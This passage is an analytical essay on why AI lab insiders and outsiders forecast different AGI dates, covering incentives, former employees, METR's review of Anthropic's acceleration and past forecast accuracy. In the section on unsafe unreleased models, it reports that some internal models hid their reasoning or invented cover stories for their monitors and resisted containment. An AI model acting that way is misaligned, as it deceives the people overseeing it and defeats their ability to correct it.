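Bénabou finds that both realism and delusion spread down a hierarchy from its leaders. A chief executive's mistake can ruin the value of an engineer's shares, while one engineer's mistake barely affects the chief executive. He adds in a 2009 working paper that critics benefit a company by catching errors early, but after it has committed its money, they also damage morale.

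The model doesn't always predict a bias toward early AGI dates, because the bias depends on which news people dread. A lab employee whose savings are mostly in company shares may dread learning that AGI is 30 years away and that the company has bought too many computers, so they have a reason to keep believing in an early date. Someone who fears that AGI will kill people may dread learning that it is two years away, so under the model they have a reason to believe in a later date or in easy solutions.

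Some evidence counts against strong denial of either kind at Anthropic. Staff speak openly about the danger, and Amodei has publicly explained how buying too much computing power could bankrupt the company. But talking about a risk is easier than acting on evidence that it has arrived. Nobody seems to have tested Bénabou's model on AI companies. Researchers could do so by showing employees the same disappointing experimental result and seeing whether those with more of their wealth in company shares are quicker to explain it away.

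### Universities have a culture too

The interviews give good reason to doubt that academics are neutral observers, so we can't assume that any difference between their expectations and those of lab staff measures the labs' bias. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism was "a cultural thing in academia", where someone who doesn't criticise appears not to know enough. A PhD student said that raising the possibility of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher added that academics might fear losing funding if they discussed it, though this researcher was describing universities from the outside.

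An academic will look more foolish for wrongly predicting AGI by 2030 than for predicting 2060 and being 25 years too late, because many others will have made the second mistake. The earlier example about silent doubters also works in reverse, since a department where those who expect AGI soon rarely speak will seem more sceptical than it is. Shane Legg complained in 2009 of the stigma against predicting AGI soon, and it evidently persisted after ChatGPT's release.

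This habit of doubt is understandable, because AI researchers have been making promises they couldn't keep for decades. But people can be sceptical out of habit without having examined the question. Another PhD student thought that most AI researchers didn't even think about automated AI research. A forecast from someone who rarely considers the subject may reflect the mood of the profession more than the evidence.

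Participants also described differences between countries. A professor from China said that companies there were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to use AI to make money. People on Weibo, a Chinese social network, thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. Participants from Germany and Britain described more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley. Chinese companies also have investors to impress, so if these impressions are accurate, money alone doesn't produce talk of imminent AGI. But these are the impressions of very few people, and Google DeepMind, whose founders were early believers, is based in London.

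### What people who leave can tell us

People who leave a lab lose its salary and daily conversation but keep what they learned there, so their predicted AGI dates should start moving later immediately only if pay or culture had shaped them. Inside knowledge may also go out of date within months when models improve quickly. Field and colleagues interviewed four former lab researchers, who had mixed views on the path to automated AI research. In such a small group, mixed views are compatible with early dates coming from either inside knowledge or pay and culture.

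The leavers we hear from are also unrepresentative. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 300 are alarmed about how soon AGI may come. A tenth of each group leaves, so there are 30 alarmed leavers and 70 others. If half of the alarmed leavers speak publicly but only a tenth of the others do, the public hears from 15 alarmed people and 7 others. About two-thirds of the leavers who speak publicly are then alarmed, compared with 30% of the staff, even though alarm had no effect on who left.

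Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 comes close to removing the financial motive. He left after four months, and employees' shares vested only after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he also said he was leaving the industry altogether, so he isn't promoting a rival lab. But he kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still benefits if investors are enthusiastic about AI.

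Coxon gave no date for AGI, but *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". He also said that many executives and senior researchers use calmer words with the press than in private. If so, the alarm that lab leaders express in public is not just a show. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. His testimony is therefore useful evidence that lab staff are sincere, but much weaker evidence that their expectations are correct.

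Coxon also described a culture that might affect insiders' judgement. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. He left because he was alarmed, so it is not surprising that he was still alarmed in early December, only three months later.

People can still expect AGI soon after leaving an AI lab, and still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

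### Daniel Kokotajlo's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and has since published enough forecasts to show how a former employee's AGI dates can change. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses two milestones on the way to AGI. The first is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The second is a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers.

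| When Kokotajlo published it | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (median) |
| By August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

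The first two rows don't show exactly how far his expectations slipped, because a scenario is not a median forecast. A later date by the start of 2026 would fit the idea that a lab's influence fades after someone leaves, but it would also fit the evidence that progress was slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

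Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier again almost two years after he left, which the influence of his former colleagues can't easily explain. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April change to faster progress on METR's published test of task length and to the strength of new models. Part of the change was a judgement call. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need to manage tasks that take a person three years, but the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded him that one year would be enough. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, cutting the required length to a third brings the date forward by about six months.

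The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), made the forecasters' dates only slightly earlier. The November change was much larger, and its main cause was inside evidence from Anthropic, where Kokotajlo had never worked. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the new forecast. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Kokotajlo received no salary from Anthropic and didn't talk with its staff every day, but its data still changed his forecast. This is what we would expect if labs have private information that points to earlier dates.

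It doesn't show that Kokotajlo reacted by the right amount. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) endorsed METR's findings and then decided that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. METR's evidence was about how fast AI speeds up AI research, not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon become an expert at everything else, which might depend on collecting data from other fields. Someone who already expected that step to be easy, as Kokotajlo did, would naturally change their forecast more in response to the same evidence.

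Kokotajlo has also swapped one set of incentives for another, since his non-profit warns about AI and its forecasts get more attention when the dates are close. He did publish later dates when progress was slow, which is some reassurance. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that by late November 2026 he expected superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, the researcher debating him, thought there was only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

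### Andrej Karpathy's return to a lab

Karpathy has moved in and out of labs several times. Daring Fireball (2026) lists his jobs as OpenAI from 2015, Tesla from 2017 to 2022, OpenAI again from 2023 to 2024, and then an education company he founded. In October 2025, more than a year after leaving OpenAI for the second time, he told Patel that it would take about a decade to build AI agents that could work like an employee or intern. He called this five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, according to Fortune (2025).

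Karpathy's forecast counts against a lasting effect of lab culture. After two periods at OpenAI, he expected much slower progress than Altman did. He said he based his forecast on intuition from about 15 years of watching other people's AI predictions succeed or fail.

His view of existing AI then changed within months, while he was still outside the labs. In October he had called some of the industry's output "slop" and preferred AI that only completed his code. By February 2026, Alberto recounts, he was writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In March he let agents adjust the training of a small language model for two days, and they found about 20 changes that improved it. He did all of this with tools he could get without working at a lab.

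Karpathy also felt nervous about no longer being at the frontier, Ma reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (2026). In May he joined Anthropic to start a team that would use Claude to speed up the research behind the company's largest training runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He had recently been a critic, but he changed his mind about AI agents before he took the job, which makes this a case of selection.

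In his announcement, he called the next few years "especially formative" but gave no new date for AGI. Seven months before joining, he recorded a forecast of about a decade, so his next one will be unusually informative. If he gave a much earlier date, we wouldn't know from the date alone whether Anthropic's culture or its unreleased models had persuaded him, but it would matter whether he could cite results that outsiders had also seen.

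### Leavers who expect a longer wait

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI able to learn as well as a human, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away, or about 2030 to 2045. Most of that range is later than the dates Altman and Amodei have given.

There is no clear earlier date to compare this forecast with, so we can't tell whether Sutskever's timeline lengthened after he left OpenAI. His new company also affects his incentives. He argued in the same interview that progress now depends on new research ideas as well as more computing power, a view that suits a small company that can't outspend OpenAI.

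Yann LeCun remained sceptical through about 12 years at Meta, which Field and colleagues count as a frontier lab. In October 2024, while he was its chief AI scientist, he suggested that human-level AI might be ten years away, and he had long argued that language models alone wouldn't get there. He has since left to run his own company, which works on a different kind of AI. He was also a professor at New York University throughout his time at Meta, so he never depended on the company alone for colleagues or status. Even so, a senior job, a large salary and a close view of the work evidently didn't make him accept the dates common at other labs.

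### Did academics change their dates after joining?

The most direct test would track academics' AGI dates from before they joined a lab to a year or two after, and compare them with the dates of similar academics who stayed in academia. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Participants described "deep believers" leaving universities for labs, but these people already expected a lot from AI, so their views after joining are weak evidence of the labs' influence. Amodei also came from academia, but he left no record of an earlier date to compare.

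The careers of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio allow a rough comparison. Hinton joined Google from the University of Toronto in 2013 and stayed for ten years, while Bengio remained at a university in Montreal. If working at Google had steadily led Hinton to expect AGI sooner, he should have adopted an early date well before Bengio did. Instead, both switched to much earlier dates in 2023, within months of the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The two are old friends and may have influenced each other, but the timing suggests that public evidence changed Hinton's forecast more than his job at Google did.

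## What do insiders know that outsiders do not?

In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an AI model that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic called it "Model 2" and described it as a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), though the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. These employees could have changed their forecasts because of a model no outsider had used, whereas Hinton changed his after everyone had seen ChatGPT.

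Outsiders already expect the next model to be better than the last one, so inside information, such as early access to a model, should change an AGI forecast only where it differs from what public trends suggest.

### What labs keep to themselves

| Private information | How it bears on an AGI date | When outsiders tend to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | They show which abilities AI already has | Weeks to months later for models the lab sells, perhaps never for the rest |
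| Results of training experiments | They show whether the next improvements will be cheap or hard | Often years later, if at all |
| Measured gains in research speed | They change the expected pace of all later progress | Within months in Anthropic's case, but only in summary |
| Plans for computing power | They limit how large future models and experiments can be | Often before the computers are running |

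Labs closely guard the results of training experiments because a rival could copy a method that works well. Researchers try out new methods on small models before they pay for a large training run, to measure how much computing power each method saves. Anthropic has sometimes called these savings "compute multipliers" (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Labs also have little reason to publicise methods that failed, so an insider may know about three failed attempts while outsiders hear only about the fourth, which worked. Private information can therefore support a later AGI date as well as an earlier one.

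Plans for computing power are much harder to hide. Data centres take a long time to build, suppliers announce contracts, and Anthropic had to describe its computing commitments before it could sell shares. But labs still keep secret how they divide their computers between projects.

### How long outsiders have to wait

The best evidence on the delay between internal use and release is a handful of dated cases, most of which give only a minimum. On 10 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so staff had it for more than three weeks before customers did. GPT-4 is an older but more complete case. OpenAI has said it finished training that model in August 2022, and it released it in March 2023, about seven months later.

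A reasonable estimate of the wait before release is therefore one to seven months for models that labs intend to sell, with no upper limit for models like Model 2. Governments can also lengthen the wait. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns.

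A delay of this size explains only a small part of the disagreement about AGI. The lab researcher who expected AI to reach 40-hour tasks after five more doublings, at four months each, was predicting a wait of 20 months. If an unreleased model were one doubling ahead of the trend, the wait would fall to 16 months. That difference matters to someone planning next year's research, but it can't explain the gap between a forecast of 2055 and one of 2029.

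Inside information about the pace of progress can have a much larger effect. If the same researcher learned that the doubling time had fallen to two months, the wait would halve to 10 months, and a forecaster who expected to wait 30 years might reasonably cut that to 15. An insider who reports having seen the next model therefore offers weaker evidence for an early date than one who can report that progress is twice as fast as last year and knows why.

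### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project, which works on such proofs.

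Outsiders who followed the news could have predicted that AI would soon solve open problems in larger numbers. Months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had solved three more of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #162*. In the week of Astra's release, Altman said models were becoming "superhuman" in some abilities, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

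They would have had trouble predicting how many, because they didn't know how often the internal model had failed. Three solved problems could mean three successes in ten attempts or three in a thousand, and at the lower rate, hundreds of solutions would seem far off. The people running the model knew how many problems they had given it. At least some OpenAI staff must also have seen many of the October results before publication, since somebody had to choose the problems and prepare the manuscripts.

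It is harder to say how useful that knowledge was for predicting an AGI date. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers, and a 9% success rate on open problems is weak evidence of whether the same model could run a company or a hospital ward. But an employee who had doubted that language models could produce new ideas, as one PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues did, would have had a good reason to reconsider earlier than outsiders.

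### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

Labs may soon keep more of their best models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models far more powerful than the public ones and hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

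Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Another option is to keep the strongest models inside the labs and sell only products built with them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down even if doing so was costly. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

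Anonymous employees who contact a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. Calling a model "too powerful to release" could also be flattering publicity for a company, but that is less likely here because several of these people accused their own executives of being out of touch with the risks. Their account is good evidence of a wide gap between internal and public models, but it gives no date for AGI. Mills notes that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

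The same sources said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. If so, the researchers hadn't seen them coming, and inside information from 2026 can't explain earlier forecasts. Amodei made his Davos prediction in January 2025, almost two years before the models that shocked his staff. He may have known about promising experiments at the time. But any secret evidence behind an old forecast should mostly be public by now, so outsiders can ask the forecaster what it was.

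### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most detailed look at a lab's private data by outsiders took place between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic, held some 15 interviews and studied internal records, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The records covered training methods, computing power, test scores for internal models and even forecasts of how a future model would perform, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

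METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure it could publish is based on an index of many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

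Outsiders would have struggled to work this out themselves. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone going only by public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Public data did offer hints. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that METR's measure of task length showed faster progress after 2024. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found fast progress among public models, but warned that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

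Readers can't check METR's main conclusion because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative and said it did so to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and details of what might slow it down. METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

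METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In a public report that August, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company sounded less certain in private, where it gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

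In this case, the public version made progress sound slower than the private one did. Anthropic had a reason to prefer a figure below two, since its safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of progress as a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders read that judgement in November, almost four months after 15 July.

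### How one estimate changed outside forecasts

Five days after METR published its findings, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named the METR report as the biggest single reason and estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI has added about 0.7, which is consistent with that estimate.

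In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group's members think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. They also now see a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, which is close to what many people mean by AGI, will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods for estimating when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI can do gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much faster they work gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median moved to February 2027. The methods roughly agree, which is reassuring,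 but they all depend heavily on data from one company, so a mistake there could affect every result.

The update also depends on which figure in METR's range is correct. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that smaller increase, it would be speeding up progress only about 1.24-fold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, according to Mowshowitz. At that speed, anyone who shared his expectations would have had little reason to change their dates.

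The biggest uncertainty is whether progress will keep speeding up. Suppose that AGI needs another 10 years of progress at the old pace. If the pace has doubled and stays there, AGI will take 5 years. If it has doubled and keeps doubling every year, AGI will take only about 2.2 years. If AGI instead needs 30 years of progress at the old pace, it will take 15 years in the first case and 3.5 in the second. METR's evidence is mainly about today's pace. It is much less informative about whether the pace will keep doubling, and an insider may be guessing about that almost as much as anyone else.

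### Do evaluators reach the same dates?

METR's staff saw much of what Anthropic's employees see, but their income doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If such evaluators came to share insiders' AGI dates, incentives would be a less convincing explanation for those dates.

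The available evidence partly supports this. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration but changed their minds after seeing the data, as we would expect if they had private information. But METR published no date for AGI and no forecasts of future models. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life". A METR evaluator could therefore accept all the figures in the assessment and still expect AGI in 2040.

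Cotra works at METR but saw only the public version, not the inside evidence. She wrote that a naive extrapolation, which assumes the acceleration compounds, pointed to superintelligence within a year. That is earlier than the two to three years Hassabis had just given for AGI.

Evaluators aren't perfectly independent either. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and later declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Evaluators are also self-selected, since people who choose to spend their careers testing AI for dangerous abilities probably take fast progress more seriously than most.

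More outsiders are gaining this sort of access. METR studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, according to its *Progress Report March–June 2026*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company. Each of these groups could ask its staff to write down an AGI date before their first day and again after their last. Even 20 such pairs would be better evidence about the effect of inside information than anything published so far, because each person's first date would serve as the comparison for their second.

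### When first-hand impressions mislead

Anthropic's employees informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. A well-known METR trial gives reason to be careful with such reports. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, as METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) highlights.

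The programmers had ample first-hand experience and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Someone who uses an unreleased model every day might make the same mistake about how much it speeds up research. It is easy to remember AI writing code in seconds and forget the time spent checking and repairing that code.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in its February 2026 progress report (METR, 2026). Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now seemed to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought both figures were probably too low, because some programmers refused to join rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. An outsider who still cites the 2025 slowdown as proof that AI doesn't help programmers is relying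 on out-of-date evidence.

In the original study, the programmers thought that tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, so the programmers overrated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their 12-fold gain would really be about 8-fold. The error could be much larger for a bigger claim, especially one that employees make informally about their own company's product.

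Anthropic's earlier surveys had problems of this sort. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions weren't detailed enough, and Anthropic's framing could have affected the replies. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts a smaller claim, that Mythos had made staff four times as productive. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, at four times the speed. The disagreement was mainly about whether the number was right, since the author would radically shorten their own timeline if persuaded that it was.

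Cotra estimates the gain without asking staff how they feel, by working backwards from METR's finding that overall progress has doubled. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computers takes 3², or 9, times as much work. Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times, after allowing for uncertainty in the first steps and for good ideas becoming harder to find.

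The ninefold figure is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that staff report, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. It would fall to 4.8 if researchers' work counted for 70% and experiments for 30%. Code output gives another check. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, from which Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

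These estimates differ widely, but the ones that don't rely on impressions still point to a real and fairly large gain. The 2025 trial is a strong reason to doubt an employee who says that AI "feels" ten times faster, but a much weaker reason to doubt METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, which is based largely on test scores and internal records.

### Can a lab hide a large lead?

Another objection is that labs compete too closely to keep a big secret for long. They hire one another's staff, read the same papers and buy similar computers, so a discovery at one company soon appears at another. When OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019, the engineer Chip Huyen called the work "very easily replicable", according to The Decoder. In April 2026, Anthropic held Mythos back from the public because of its hacking abilities, while OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for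 a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Within two months of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

This is a good argument against the idea that one lab is secretly years ahead of the others. It is less persuasive against the idea that the labs are ahead of the public, because several labs can know the same thing and all keep quiet. OpenAI's staff may have guessed most of what METR found at Anthropic, since they had their own results to compare it with, but a university researcher had none. Outsiders also have far less computing power, so they can't do everything that lab staff can, even with the same model.

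Still, the main conclusions tend to get out even when the evidence doesn't. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised anyone, because people at the labs had been saying for months that their inside information pointed to short timelines. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had publicly estimated that AI was speeding up its progress at least 1.5-fold. On this view, outsiders already had the information and had discounted it too heavily. But people who had joined a lab because they expected AGI soon, or who owned its shares, might have said the same things without any inside evidence. Although most of the supporting data remained secret, METR's estimate persuaded forecasters whom the labs' own statements had not, because it came from people who had seen the data and had much less to gain from the answer.

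## Whose forecasts have come true?

Nobody can score most AGI dates yet, because they are still in the future. Amodei's Davos forecast runs to the end of 2027 and Altman's to January 2029, while the median LEAP expert said 2050. Even when a date arrives, people may disagree about whether the forecast came true, as Brockman and Hassabis already disagree about whether AGI is here.

Forecasts of nearer milestones can partly substitute for a track record on AGI dates. Forecasters have predicted when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem, how long a task it could manage and how much code it would write, and some of those forecasts have come due. Outsiders and some of the people who built AI badly underestimated its ability in mathematics. Lab leaders' forecasts were sometimes close and sometimes far too early. However, a forecaster who accurately predicts next year's test scores can still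 get the AGI date wrong by misjudging how much more AGI requires.

### Choosing forecasts fairly

Forecasts should be selected for comparison before checking how they turned out. Otherwise, a writer could make every insider seem to be selling something by listing only Elon Musk's missed dates, or make every outsider seem unable to foresee progress by listing only the mathematics forecasts.

The lab leaders' claims below meet three conditions: the speaker ran a frontier lab at the time, the claim came with a date, and that date had passed by early December 2026. Three of the five claims appeared in LEAP's publications of November 2025, when two of those three had not yet come due. The other two, a 2023 remark by Amodei and an early one by Musk, are included because they are well known, which is a weaker reason because people tend to remember forecasts that were very right or very wrong.

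The LEAP forecasts used here are those about AI's abilities that we can already judge from public results. This is unfair to the panel because it leaves out forecasts that may prove too optimistic. If an expert predicts a test score of 75% by 2030, a score of 90% in 2026 is enough to show that the forecast was too low, but if the score were 40% in 2026, we couldn't judge the forecast until 2030. Similarly, the panel expected driverless cars to go from 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 to 20% in 2030, which could still turn out to be much too high.

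Forecasts with short, fixed deadlines don't have this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey about five tests of AI at the end of 2025. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
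| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |

These forecasters did well. Their forecasts were clearly too low on two tests, too high on one and almost exactly right on the others. Longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. Murphy and colleagues mention a 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT's release, in which both AI experts and about 80 superforecasters significantly underestimated how much progress AI would make by 2025.

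### What the panel expected in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP asked its panel, in August and September 2025, whether AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

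It happened twice within about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal model's proof that smooth motion can break down in a finite time under the equations that describe how fluids flow, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

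An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. But it is evidence about who understood the situation better. Suppose one forecaster had given a 50% chance by 2027 and another 10%. If we had no prior view about which of them understood AI progress better, we should now favour the one who said 50% by five to one.

The panel's error looks larger when measured in years. If the median expert's probability rises steadily from 20% in 2030 to 60% in 2040, it passes 50% in about 2038, 12 years after the event. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

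The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath were also too low. Its first three tiers contain problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days, and the best score when LEAP asked was 19%. The median expert predicted 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of the experts predicted 90% or more. The public's median was 50%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the much harder fourth tier, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. LEAP didn't ask about that tier, but a model that solves nearly all of its problems should easily pass 75% on the easier ones.

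The misses on both Millennium proofs and the FrontierMath score probably have the same cause, a single jump in mathematical ability, so they are closer to one large surprise than to three.

### Why the doubters were wrong

The experts who gave low odds wrote down sensible reasons. Some said that Millennium problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that existing kinds of AI couldn't produce, and several thought AI would need an entirely new design. One specialist said that AI could get new results only by applying known techniques, and that top mathematicians would find those results very easy. Others pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

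Forecasters who gave high odds often cited a remark by Hassabis. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do so within "a year or year and a half". Most of those who gave low odds didn't mention this or dismissed it as corporate talk. One instead quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. OpenAI published its proof 15 months after the president's remark.

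In this case, panelists who trusted an insider did better than those who trusted a distinguished outsider, but they were somewhat lucky, because the solution came from a different lab than the insider's.

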